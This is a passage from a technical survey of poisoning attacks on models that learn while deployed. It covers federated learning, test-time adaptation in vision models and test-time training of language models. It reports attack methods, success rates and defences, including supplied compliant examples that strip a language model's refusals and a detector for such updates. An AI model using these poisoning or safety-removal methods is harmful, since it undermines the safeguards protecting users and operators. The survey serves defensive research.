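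An attacker who could add several poisoned examples succeeded at least 94% of the time on the shopping records at every clipping limit. The tightest limit raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from about one to more than five. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to 7% but also cut the classifier's accuracy by three quarters.

The test closest to continuous updating started with a model trained without any protection and used clipping and a little noise only during retraining. Attacks with a single poisoned example succeeded 18% of the time instead of 47%, and attacks with several succeeded 62% of the time instead of 100%. An attacker therefore needs more poisoned examples to succeed as often, which helps if they are hard to submit, but a determined attacker can keep adding them.

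### What white-box tests on small datasets can establish

A successful white-box attack shows that the defence is unsafe against an attacker with that access. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the defence is safe, because a better attack may exist. For example, if clipping had been tested only against random label flips, it would have looked like a sound defence against attacks on overall accuracy.

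White-box tests also don't show how likely an outsider is to succeed. The backdoor experiments, unusually, measured the same attack with and without access to the weights, and how much that access helped depended on the trigger. Hu and Duan's more recent theory still assumes an attacker who knows both the current model and its dataset. Some current experiments use weaker attackers. *Online AutoML* (2026) tests label flipping and random noise, neither of which requires the weights, on a system that learns from data streamed from connected devices.

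The larger gap is that honest data did not change over time in most of these experiments. They fed a fixed dataset to the model in pieces, so the digit 7 looked the same at the end of the stream as at the beginning. That favours any defence that rejects unfamiliar examples, since it rarely has to distinguish an attack from a real change. It also hides the harm of learning slowly. A filter that keeps 80% of honest digits might discard nearly all the early examples of a new kind of fraud.

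Researchers have been slow to fill these gaps. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes poisoning of continually trained models as largely unexplored, and points out that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the data is false. That assumption can fail in a stream even if the attacker supplies little of the data overall, because the attacker can send all the poisoned data at once. In the same year, the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still listed online and accumulative poisoning as subjects for future research.

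## Experiments where participants send gradients

A server that receives only gradients can't filter examples, so it has to rely on its aggregation rule. The equivalence theorem doesn't settle whether false data can match false gradients in whole neural networks or against servers that use a robust rule instead of averaging, so most of the evidence on those questions comes from experiments.

### A small shift in every weight

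Robust rules reject gradients that stand out, but Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that an attacker can do serious damage with gradients that don't. For each weight, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and every machine it controls sends the mean shifted by z standard deviations. If everyone's data comes from the same distribution, the attacker can make good enough estimates from its own machines, without seeing anyone else's gradient.

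Suppose there are 50 participants, of whom ten are false. For one weight, the 40 honest values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so nearly a third of them are negative. The false participants all send −1, which is one standard deviation below the honest mean (z = 1) and doesn't stand out among the honest values. The average falls from 1 to 0.6, but the median falls further, to about 0.36, and a trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest values falls to about 0.37. The version of the trimmed mean that Baruch and colleagues tested keeps the 30 values nearest the median and gives roughly zero, so the weight would barely change. The robust rules do worse than averaging here because they discard high honest values that would have offset the false ones.

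The more participants the attacker has, the larger z can be. An attacker with 24 of 50 participants controls the median if just two honest values lie further out than the false ones. Baruch and colleagues calculate that z can then be 1.75. This is a little too high, because their formula counts all 50 participants as honest. Counting only the 26 honest ones gives about 1.4. They never used a z above 1.5 in their experiments.

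Krum, which compares whole vectors, does worst of all. In a large model, a false gradient that is off by one standard deviation on every weight is about as far from a typical honest gradient as two honest gradients are from each other. But the false gradients are identical, so they have the closest neighbours and Krum selects one of them.

Baruch and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, which reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% false participants and z = 1, it lost 28% of that accuracy under averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan (a rule that combines Krum with a trimmed mean) and 66% under Krum. The loss under Krum left the network at about 20% accuracy, almost the same as when every participant sent the shifted values. Even with 5% false participants, the network lost a third of its accuracy under Krum.

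An attacker can also use the permitted range to plant a backdoor. With 24% false participants and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, a bright square in the corner of an image made the model give the attacker's chosen answer 81% to 95% of the time under the three robust rules, compared with 7% under averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 points under the robust rules. An operator training a new model might not recognise this drop as a problem.

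Averaging is still unsafe. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule can have one participant send a huge gradient to break averaging and use the rest for the small shift.

### Images that imitate a false gradient

Bouaziz and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can only submit images could do the same damage to a neural network. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers and their main network had 1.6 million weights, so most malicious gradients can't be produced exactly by any image. The researchers approximated them with gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research that reconstructs someone's training images from the gradients they sent. Here the attacker starts from a malicious gradient and adjusts the pixels until the images' gradient resembles it.

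The experiments used three malicious gradients: one that reverses the direction of training, one at right angles to that direction, and the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*. The table gives results for the small shift. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Training method | False gradients | Images that imitate them |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, averaging | 10.2% accuracy with 1% poison | Three of four runs diverged with 1% poison |
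| Plain gradient descent, Multi-Krum | 41.7% with 1%, 15.0% with 5% | Drastic loss of accuracy with 5% |
| Adam, averaging | 10.2% with 1% | 66.3% with 1%, 62.1% with 20% |

A small share of poisoned images can ruin a neural network, although less reliably than false gradients can. The averaging result seems to contradict Baruch and colleagues, who found averaging the most resistant rule. The results differ because Bouaziz and colleagues chose the size of the shift to do the most damage under each rule, and averaging doesn't limit that size.

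Adam is a common training method that rescales each weight's step, which stops a single false gradient from moving the weights far off course. With Adam, the poisoned images only slowed training. Without an attack, the network reached its best accuracy of 67.1% after four passes through the data. With 20% poison, it took 22 passes to reach 62.1%, which makes training more expensive. Adam isn't a dependable defence, though. When Bouaziz and colleagues used it to train a vision transformer, a different type of network, the other two attacks could still reduce the network to guessing if the share of poison was high enough.

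Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% false inputs, rejected every image that imitated a reversed gradient when these made up 1% of the data. It accepted 92% of the images that imitated the small shift, but acceptance didn't guarantee that the attack would succeed. Overall, the rule made the model more robust but slightly less accurate.

The images in the table were all valid, with ordinary pixel values and a real label. The attack was stronger without that restriction. It was weaker when each image had to stay very close to a real photograph, so a human moderator, if there is one, might be able to catch the most harmful images. Choosing the best version of the model from the whole run also limited the damage, which suggests that an operator who keeps and tests old versions could recover.

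The 1% figure depends on an attacker who sees the current weights before every training step, knows the training method and aggregation rule, and has a sample of similar data. The attacker searches for new images at each step and inserts them into every batch for 50 passes through the data. Someone who uploads pictures to an online service can do almost none of this. A participant in federated learning receives the weights, but on a large system they may rarely be invited to take part.

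### Changing only the labels

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, restrict the attacker further, to relabeling some of the existing images. The attacker can access the labels of a fraction k of each batch and change at most a fraction b of those, which is at most a fraction kb of all labels.

At each step, the attacker chooses labels that minimise the inner product

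⟨honest gradient, poisoned gradient⟩

Under averaging, each label contributes separately to this number, so the attacker can calculate how much each flip would help, rank the flips and make the best ones until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for one step of softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for more than two classes. It may not be the best choice over a whole run, because the attacker doesn't plan ahead.

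They tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using softmax regression and a small neural network. Flipping as few as 5% of the labels could lower accuracy or make training unstable, and deliberately chosen flips generally did more harm than the same number of random ones. Being able to reach more of the labels helped the attacker more than flipping a larger share of the reachable ones. An attacker who can reach half the labels and flip a tenth of them changes 5% of the total, as does one who can reach 5% and flip them all, but the first can choose the most damaging flips from a larger pool.

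The attack also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, doing nearly as much harm as *A Little Is Enough*. The trimmed-mean comparison is less impressive because *A Little Is Enough* used a fixed shift of three standard deviations. When false participants are few, a rule that drops the most extreme 10% of values at each end will discard nearly all values shifted that far, so a smaller shift would have been a tougher benchmark.

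Defences that filter gradients by length have little to detect, because the attacker's gradients were between 0.04% and 2.8% longer than honest ones. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) plotted gradients from several recent poisoning attacks and found that poisoned examples produced much longer gradients than honest ones, so it removes outliers. The two results are compatible because that paper measured single examples, while the smaller differences are for a participant's whole contribution. Still, an operator who tests a filter only on attacks with long gradients will overestimate how well it works.

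This attacker, too, can read the weights and gradients throughout training. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without that access could train a substitute model on whatever data is available to it, but they expect this attack to be weaker.

A robust rule may be the wrong choice if an attacker can falsify only labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that averaging has a lower error than leading robust rules when honest participants' data differ enough. In that case, no rule can beat averaging by more than a constant factor. A false label can change a gradient by only a limited amount, so averaging dilutes its effect, while a robust rule may exclude honest participants with unusual data. Experiments with 10% of participants poisoned were consistent with this result. *Topology-Independent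 Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies the same question for networks without a central server.

Even when averaging is the best available rule, it can lead to the losses that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi measured. The server also has to know that participants can't send false gradients.

### How much worse are false gradients?

In the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, false gradients did more damage than the images imitating them. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* suggests that such a gap would persist even if attackers found better images. It analyzes instability, meaning sensitivity to a single honest example, under a robust rule that averages the most mutually consistent gradients. When f of n participants are false, false data adds instability in proportion to f/(n − f). If at least a third of participants are false, false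 gradients add instability at least in proportion to √(f/(n − 2f)). With 49 false participants out of 100, the first expression is 0.96 and the second is 4.9.

The proof uses an attacker who watches the exchange and switches to a completely different gradient when one honest example changes. Someone who poisons data can't do that, because their gradients must come from the loss function and they must choose their dataset before training starts. The paper has no matching proof below one third. In a small simulation with 15 participants, false gradients did more harm than the worst possible false data for every number of false participants from one to seven.

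One of these restrictions is weaker when a model is continuously updated. If participants contribute new data each week, a poisoner can choose this week's data after seeing last week's model, as Bouaziz and colleagues let their attacker do at every step. The gap may therefore be narrower in such a system than the proof implies.

The paper recommends zero-knowledge proofs as a cryptographic defence. Participants would prove, without revealing their data, that their gradient came from a dataset they had committed to and that the data lay within an allowed range. An attacker could then no longer send false gradients but could still supply false data, so the server would need a robust rule to deal with it. Participants in a continuously updated system would also have to make a new commitment whenever their data changed.

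### How many participants can an attacker control?

In most of these experiments, the attacker controls between 1% and nearly half of the participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that such shares are unrealistic for commercial systems. Two of them worked at Google, which uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Buying those phones would cost over $6 billion at their estimate of $25 each. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who falsify data, and 0.01% for those who send false gradients, because doing so requires breaking into the software on each device.

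With so few participants attacking, attacks on general accuracy did limited harm. Under plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of participants supplied false data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% sent false gradients. False gradients did more harm on a set of shopping records, where accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.4%. With a robust rule, accuracy fell by at most about one point. Clipping each participant's update worked as well as rules that need far more computation. In a longer test, 0.1% of participants sent false gradients for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5% under clipping.

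Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the resilience of averaging to sampling. Their CIFAR-10 server chose 25 participants per round, so if one participant in 10,000 is false, the server chooses a false one about once every 400 rounds. But they scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, and they note that under averaging, a single false gradient of unlimited size ends all further learning. A model could therefore reach 83%, collapse when the first false participant appeared, and still score 83%. Highest accuracy is a reasonable measure if the operator trains a model once and keeps the best version, but it reveals little about what happens after an attack on a model that people use while it learns. The results for clipping and robust rules are better evidence, especially the 5,000-round test.

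Their conclusion also covers only attacks on general accuracy. In an appendix, they acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a federated model despite state-of-the-art defences.

Farhadkhani and colleagues offer the equivalence theorem as a reply to this kind of argument, since an attacker who can use false data doesn't need to break into any devices. The theorem addresses the difficulty of gaining access better than it addresses the small number of attackers, because Shejwalkar and colleagues had already allowed for false data and still found little harm when 0.1% of participants were compromised. They assume that the operator can keep out mass-produced fake participants, and say that a company that can't should fix that before using federated learning.

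Bouaziz and colleagues dispute the 0.1% figure. They cite estimates that bots made up 5% to 15% of Twitter's users, and argue that operators should plan for far more than a fraction of a percent. But those bots weren't all working for one attacker, and posting on a website is much easier than joining a phone keyboard's training system, which can check that the device is running genuine software. The realistic share of malicious participants probably depends mostly on what it costs to create each one. Newer research hasn't adopted the lower figures. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's main attack budget is 5% of labels, 50 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for participants who falsify data.

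Both sides' results support one simple precaution, capping the amount of data each participant can contribute. Shejwalkar and colleagues found a cap highly effective against false data, even with plain averaging, and the equivalence proof no longer applies once there is a cap. But a cap doesn't stop an attacker who can open thousands of accounts.

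## Experiments on vision models that adapt to the images they are shown

A vision model that uses test-time adaptation trains on the images people ask it to classify. An attacker can therefore change the model with an ordinary request, without labeling data or sending gradients.

Operators have a good reason to accept this risk, because adapting can make a model much more accurate on degraded images. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) tested an 18-layer network that classified 93% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. With its weights frozen, its accuracy fell to 64.8% in simulated fog and 19.2% at low contrast. After it adapted to 40 batches of similar images with Tent, the entropy method described in the first section, its accuracy was 85.4% in fog and 84.3% at low contrast.

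### How a batch changes the model

Most of these methods adapt a network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the internal features that the network computes from each image. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the layer converts a feature's value z to

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are trained weights. An ordinary network uses values of μ and σ stored during training. If fog lowers a feature in every image, the stored mean is wrong for all of them. The simplest form of adaptation recomputes μ and σ from the current batch. Tent does this too, and also takes a gradient step on γ and β to lower the entropy of the predictions.

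Tent recomputes the normalization statistics for each batch and uses them only for the predictions on that batch. Its gradient updates to the scale and shift parameters, γ and β, persist, and in its usual implementation they first affect the next batch. An attacker can therefore harm users whose images are in the same batch through the statistics, or later users through the gradient updates.

Suppose five images have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one feature, and an attacker changes the fifth value to 25. The mean rises from 3 to 7 and the standard deviation from 1.4 to 9.1. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer's outputs are:

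| Image's value | Honest batch | Fifth value is 25 | Fifth value is 25, median replaces mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.41 | −0.66 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.71 | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.71 | −0.33 | 0.10 |
| Fifth image | 1.41 | 1.99 | 2.22 |

The fourth image's feature value was above average and is now below it, although the image itself has not changed. Many networks replace negative values with zero at the next step, so this feature would disappear from all four benign images. A real attacker has to submit valid images and can't choose feature values freely, so one image is rarely enough to cause this effect.

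### Changing other answers in the same batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* introduced this kind of attack as the Distribution Invading Attack. In each trial, the attacker picks someone else's image and a wrong label at random, then adjusts their own images until the network assigns that label to the other person's image. The attacker knows the current weights and can read every image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. They don't need to know the operator's adaptation method, because the main version of the attack ignores the gradient step and works only through μ and σ.

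The table gives success rates across six adaptation methods, with 200 images per batch. The "C" in each dataset's name marks a version with simulated corruptions such as fog, snow and blur. ImageNet-C has larger photographs and many more categories than the CIFAR datasets.

| Dataset | 5% of batch altered | 10% altered | 20% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 26–47% | 72–94% | About 100% |
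| ImageNet-C | 93–99% | 100% | – |

The attacker could use any valid image in these tests, however strange it looked. When the changes had to be almost invisible, the attacker needed to control 16% of the batch to succeed nearly every time on ImageNet-C. When the attacker controlled 20% of a CIFAR-10-C batch, one version of the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the remaining images by only about 2%.

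Another version of the attack is designed to cause as many errors as possible. With 10% of the batch under the attacker's control, it raised the error rate on untouched ImageNet-C images from 43–48% to 70–79%. But it needs the correct label for every image, and Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that even an insider would see only the model's predictions. When they used predictions instead of labels, the attack lost almost all its effect. They then designed a label-free attack that pushes the internal features of other people's images away from the centre of their predicted class, and it did about as much damage as the original. The attacker still needs the current weights and everyone's images.

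The operator can limit all these attacks by relying less on the batch's statistics. One option is to give the stored training statistics 60% of the weight and the batch's statistics 40%, and to use only stored statistics in the last few layers. On ImageNet-C with 10% of images altered, this cut the success rate of the Distribution Invading Attack by about half for a standard network, with almost no loss of accuracy. Giving the stored statistics more weight would protect the model further but would also undo the adaptation.

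*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. In the five-image example, the fourth image's value stays above zero but shrinks from 0.71 to 0.10, because MedBN still computes the spread from an average of squared distances. Making the spread robust as well gave strong protection but lowered accuracy substantially.

Even so, MedBN reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 98% to 0.4% on ImageNet-C with 10% of images altered, and from 84% to 19% on CIFAR-10-C with 20% altered. With 40% altered on CIFAR-10-C, attacks against MedBN succeeded 38% of the time. MedBN also raised the error rate on ImageNet-C without an attack from 66.6% to 69.6%.

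Those figures may overstate the protection, because an attacker who follows gradients gets little guidance from a median. Slightly changing any value except the middle one doesn't move it. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, avoided this problem by preparing their images on a copy of the network that used means instead of medians. Their attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. The two results aren't directly comparable, because their attack changes the answer only on images that carry a trigger. Still, a low success rate for an attacker who optimises through the median doesn't show that the median is safe.

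### Damage that lasts beyond the batch

Cong and colleagues study an attacker who wants to lower accuracy for later users. The attacker can submit images but can't see the model's weights, architecture or answers. The attacker does know the adaptation method and has data similar to the model's training data, so they prepare the poisoned images on a substitute model.

The attack on Tent uses images chosen to make the substitute model as uncertain as possible, since high entropy produces a large loss for Tent to reduce. It worked slowly, taking 40 poisoned batches, or 8,000 images, to lower accuracy by about 20 points in one test. When a fifth of the stream was poisoned, the CIFAR-10 network lost 2.9 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and 11.6 on low-contrast ones.

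A method called DUA was much easier to damage. It keeps a running average of μ and σ and updates it after every image. Ten images with random noise cut a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%, and the attacker didn't have to calculate any gradients. Ten images were enough because DUA's settings give early images more weight. The first image gets about 10% of the weight in the running average, and the weight given to each new image falls towards 0.5% as more arrive. The first ten images therefore supply about 55% of the average, while ten images that arrive after several hundred others supply only about 5%.

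Rifat and colleagues note that frequent resets would remove the threat from poison that builds up across batches. But fully resetting DUA would also restore its high initial learning rate, so an attacker who knew the schedule could time an attack for just after a reset.

Even without a reset, clean images can undo the damage from poisoned ones. After Cong and colleagues sent DUA 500 poisoned images and then 500 clean ones, its accuracy on blurred photographs was 66.2%. When the clean images came first, its accuracy was 44.4%, below the frozen model's 58.1%. They call recovery inevitable in their attacks, so an attacker who wants lasting harm must keep sending poisoned images. A model that makes safety-critical decisions could still cause an accident before it recovers.

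The number of weights that adapt also affects how easily a model can be attacked. A method called TTT trains much of the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, whereas DUA and Tent change only the normalisation layers. Cong and colleagues found TTT the easiest to attack of the four methods they tested. Adapting to 5,000 unpoisoned images raised its accuracy on blurred photographs by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points.

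### Attackers with less access

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* argues that earlier work exaggerated the danger by giving attackers too much access. The attacker in this paper knows the model's original weights, perhaps from a public download, but not the adapted ones. They see the model's answers to their own images but nothing from other users, and they must submit poisoned images during normal use, mixed into the stream of images the model receives. The table gives the error rate on other users' CIFAR-10-C images. EATA is an entropy method that filters out uncertain images, and CoTTA averages the weights over time.

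| Attack | Tent | EATA | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 18.0% | 16.5% |
| Distribution Invading Attack, modified | 26.0% | 18.9% | 17.7% |
| Attack by Cong and colleagues, modified | 33.8% | 23.4% | 16.6% |
| New attack with uncertain images | 73.9% | 29.7% | 17.5% |
| New attack with confidently misclassified images | 54.1% | 45.2% | 18.1% |

The earlier attacks lost most of their effect, except against Tent. Across seven adaptation methods, they raised the average error from 18.3% to 20.1% and 21.7%. The new attacks raised it to about 36%, mostly by increasing the errors of the simpler methods. A frozen model made errors on 43.8% of these images, far more than CoTTA under attack but far fewer than Tent under attack.

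Hiding the adapted weights gave almost no protection against the new attacks. The attacker trains a copy of the model to reproduce the probabilities that the original returns for the attacker's own images. Uncertain images prepared on this copy raised Tent's error to 73.9%, compared with 73.6% for images prepared on the real weights. Returning only the chosen label would probably make the model harder to copy.

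The attacker also has to raise the model's error on images they have never seen. To make the effect carry over, they keep the model's internal features for the poisoned images close to those for ordinary images. Without this constraint, the attack that uses confidently misclassified images barely changed Tent's error, which was 20.2%, compared with 54.1% with the constraint.

Tent can also lose accuracy without an attacker. Over a long stream of changing CIFAR-100-C corruptions, it misclassified 60.3% of images, compared with 46.2% for the frozen model. An operator who saw such a decline couldn't assume that an attacker had caused it.

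The paper recommends three defences, which it added one at a time to simple entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C:

| Defences | Error with confidently misclassified images | Error with uncertain images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Ignore uncertain images | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Also require consistent answers on augmented images | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Also average the weights over time | 20.2% | 19.8% |

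The first defence is strict: with ten classes, the model learns only from images for which it gives its answer a probability of roughly 98% or more. This blocks many uncertain images but few that the attacker has caused the model to misclassify with high confidence. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in two other filters. When 20% of the images in a batch were malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the filters were still malicious.

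The second defence checks the model's answers on altered versions of each image, which can disrupt carefully chosen pixel changes. The third keeps a copy of the weights that moves only 0.1% of the way towards the current weights at each update. With all three defences together, the error was close to the 19.7% that Tent had without an attack. Randomly restoring some weights to their original values helped on its own but gave no further improvement when combined with the other three.

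An attacker who prepares for these defences can partly overcome them. CoTTA, which uses weight averaging, initially reduced the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%. The rate rose to about 41% after they applied blurring, cropping and flipping to their images, although they had never optimised the attack against averaging.

Their attack in effect installs a backdoor after the model is released. The attacker knows only the original weights, and changes each pixel of their own images by at most about 6% of its range. When these images are in the same batch as a picture containing the trigger, the model gives that picture the attacker's chosen label. The attack worked between 67% and 97% of the time across three datasets and five adaptation methods, including two that filter out images the model is uncertain about.

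Operators rarely have correct labels for incoming images, so they usually can't monitor accuracy. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore tried to hide their attack by keeping the predictions on other images looking normal. This goal conflicted with the attack in 99.9% of optimisation steps, and giving the two goals equal priority cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 38%. Their final method, which prioritises the attack, kept the overall mix of predicted labels close to normal. However, it disturbed another measure, which compares the model's predictions before and after small changes to an image, as much as an attack with no concealment did. An operator with a record of the model's normal behaviour might notice that.

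*R.I.P* (2024) describes an attack that makes a continually adapting model collapse without access to its weights, its training data or other users' images. Making a model collapse is a cruder goal than changing one chosen answer, but the attacker needs to know much less.

### What evasion research contributes

Methods for making poisoned images come largely from research on evasion attacks, which follow the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's pixels. Cong and colleagues also resize the image randomly between steps so that the changes work on other models as well as their substitute model.

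To poison an adapting model, an attacker uses the same method but calculates the loss on someone else's image. In a frozen model, that loss has no gradient with respect to the attacker's pixels, because one person's image can't affect another person's answer. In an adapting model, the images share values of μ and σ, which creates a gradient the attacker can follow.

Evasion research also produced a defence called adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on altered images with their correct labels. This makes the model's internal features less sensitive to small changes, so each altered image should also shift the batch statistics less. With 8 altered images in a batch of 200, adversarial training cut the success rate of the Distribution Invading Attack on ImageNet-C by about 80%. With 32 altered images, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Combining adversarial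 training with the 60% weight on stored statistics reduced the success rate to about 20% when 20 images were altered.

Cong and colleagues adversarially trained TTT on their own kind of poisoned image, and 100 such images then failed to lower its accuracy. But the training itself made the model less accurate, and each pass through the data took about 13 times as long.

Adversarial training protects a particular set of weights, so it can't be a complete defence against an attacker who is trying to change those weights. Suppose a classifier separates two kinds of image by whether a feature is above 5. Unaltered images have values of 2 or 8, and an attacker can change a value by at most 2. No altered image can cross the threshold, so this classifier is perfectly robust to evasion.

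Now suppose the threshold adapts by moving a tenth of the way towards the value of each new image. The attacker takes nine images with a value of 8, raises their values to 10 and submits them. The classifier gets all nine right, but its threshold moves from 5 to 8.06, so it gets the next unaltered image with a value of 8 wrong. A robustness test before release would have missed this failure because it appears only after the model has adapted to the attacker's images.

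## Experiments on language models that update while in use

Language models can train on unlabelled data more directly than vision models can, because each word in a passage serves as the label for predicting it from the words before it. In test-time training on a user's message, the service usually updates only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it discards after the reply or at the end of the session.

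This training lowers the model's perplexity on the message, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

where n is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If training raises those probabilities to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, argue that a model that predicts a question better should also answer it better. If x is the question and y the correct answer, one gradient step on x changes the log-probability of y by approximately

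η⟨∇log p(x), ∇log p(y | x)⟩

This is the inner product from the theory of poisoning. Hu and colleagues calculated it for a Llama model with eight billion weights, and it was zero or higher in 98.75% of batches of questions and answers. Their method improved performance in specialist subjects by at least 20%.

If the question is harmful, the same step could make a harmful answer more likely. It could also make a refusal more likely, because safety-trained models usually refuse such questions. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

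### Training on requests, examples and answers

Antonelli and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on 50 harmful requests. They generated ten answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one was harmful. Without a trained adapter, the average success rate was 4%. The table gives the rates after they trained one.

| What the model trains on | Average success over ten tries |
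|---|---|
| The request alone | 17% |
| Five other harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant answer | 95% |
| The request and the opening words of a compliant answer | 93% |

These averages use the number of training steps that worked best for each model. This choice matters a lot for the first row, where the average is 13% if every model is trained for one step and 6% if every model is trained for ten. The two largest models barely changed. Llama 3 70B rose from 4% to 8% at best, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its original 2%. When Antonelli and colleagues trained two models, one with 120 billion weights, through a commercial fine-tuning service, the success rate was zero. Training on the request alone therefore looks like a modest risk, mainly for smaller models. However, Antonelli and colleagues used plain requests, and an attacker who worded a request to exploit the update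 might succeed more often.

The result for supplied examples is much more robust. With five steps for every model, the success rate is still 95%, and a single example was enough to do substantial damage in most configurations. When Antonelli and colleagues put the same five examples in the conversation without updating the weights, the success rate was only 11%, so most of the effect came from the updates. Examples from one category of harm, such as cybercrime, also made the models comply with requests from other categories, with success rates above 85% for almost every pair. Through the commercial service, ten steps were enough to make the 120-billion-weight model give harmful answers to all 50 requests, for less than $2.

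An attacker who can supply the answers a model trains on already has a lot of power. Supplying them is a small fine-tuning attack, and researchers already knew that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. Attackers can't supply answers to a chat service that trains only on users' questions.

A few training steps on a single example can also break a model, making it repeat the words it has just learned or produce gibberish. An automated judge can mistake such an answer for a successful attack because it begins like a compliant one. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 broken answers, and their judge, another language model, classified all of them as harmful. Simple rules that look for repetition and similar faults caught 45. The other five were neat lists of steps with unfilled placeholders in place of content. A second language model, which checks whether an answer has real content,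 caught all 50. The success rates above count only answers that passed this check.

The correction may explain why, on the commercial service, the supplied examples worked on 56% of requests to an eight-billion-parameter model after five training steps but only 2% after ten. The extra training probably broke the model.

Antonelli and colleagues also propose a detector that ignores the user's data and measures what the update did to the model. The operator keeps a secret set of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening of a compliant answer. After an update, the operator calculates how far the model's perplexity on each opening has fallen, and then computes

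d = average fall / standard deviation of the falls

The operator flags the update if d exceeds a threshold, which differs between models. For example, an average fall of 8 with a standard deviation of 10 gives d = 0.8, just above the threshold of 0.77 for Qwen3 8B. In tests on four models, the detector caught every attack that used supplied examples and flagged at most 2% of harmless updates. An attacker who guessed the secret questions could probably evade it, a case Antonelli and colleagues leave to future work.

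### Learning from majority votes

Some systems use reinforcement learning at test time, training on rewards instead of on the text itself. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which the model answers a maths problem 64 times and the system rewards answers that match the most common one. The method needs no answer key and helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

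Khattar and colleagues mixed harmful requests with competition maths problems, so that about 38% of the prompts were harmful. They tested five small models with three collections of harmful requests and concluded that the training amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. Their results support this better for refusing than for complying. In 13 of the 15 combinations, the model complied with fewer harmful requests after training. The model had complied with most harmful requests before training in only three combinations, and its compliance rate then went from 82% to 94%, from 90% to 88% and from 74% to zero.

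They attribute the imbalance to the way the system counts votes, which compares only the last token of each answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 16 of the 64 answers are refusals with the same ending and the other 48 are harmful answers with different endings, the refusal ending gets the most votes and training amplifies it, even though most of the answers were harmful. This could explain how a model that usually complied learned to refuse everything.

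The harmful requests also made the models worse at maths. Normal training raised one Llama model's accuracy from 22% to 31.5%, but when harmful requests were mixed in, it ended between 18% and 22%. Another model scored zero in one test. The models had started to reuse stock phrases whatever the problem, and one often answered 0. So an attacker can carry out an availability attack even if the model refuses their requests.

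When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless instructions to the maths problems, all five models complied with more harmful requests. The largest increase was from 4% to 20%. The researchers suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more compliant in general.

The strongest attack tested combined a harmful request and a maths problem in one prompt. The vote then depended on the maths answer, but the reward reinforced the whole response, including the harmful part. One model's compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from about 1% to 45%. Prompts built from a different collection of harmful requests had a small and temporary effect on the same model. A filter that gives no reward unless the winning answer is a number worked against plain harmful requests but not against the combined prompts, whose answers do contain a number.

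### Identical conversations with updates on and off

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) study an attacker whose only access is an ordinary chat window. The service answers each message, trains an adapter on it for one step using the method of Hu and colleagues, and keeps the adapter until the session ends. The attacker knows that the service learns during a session but not how it does so.

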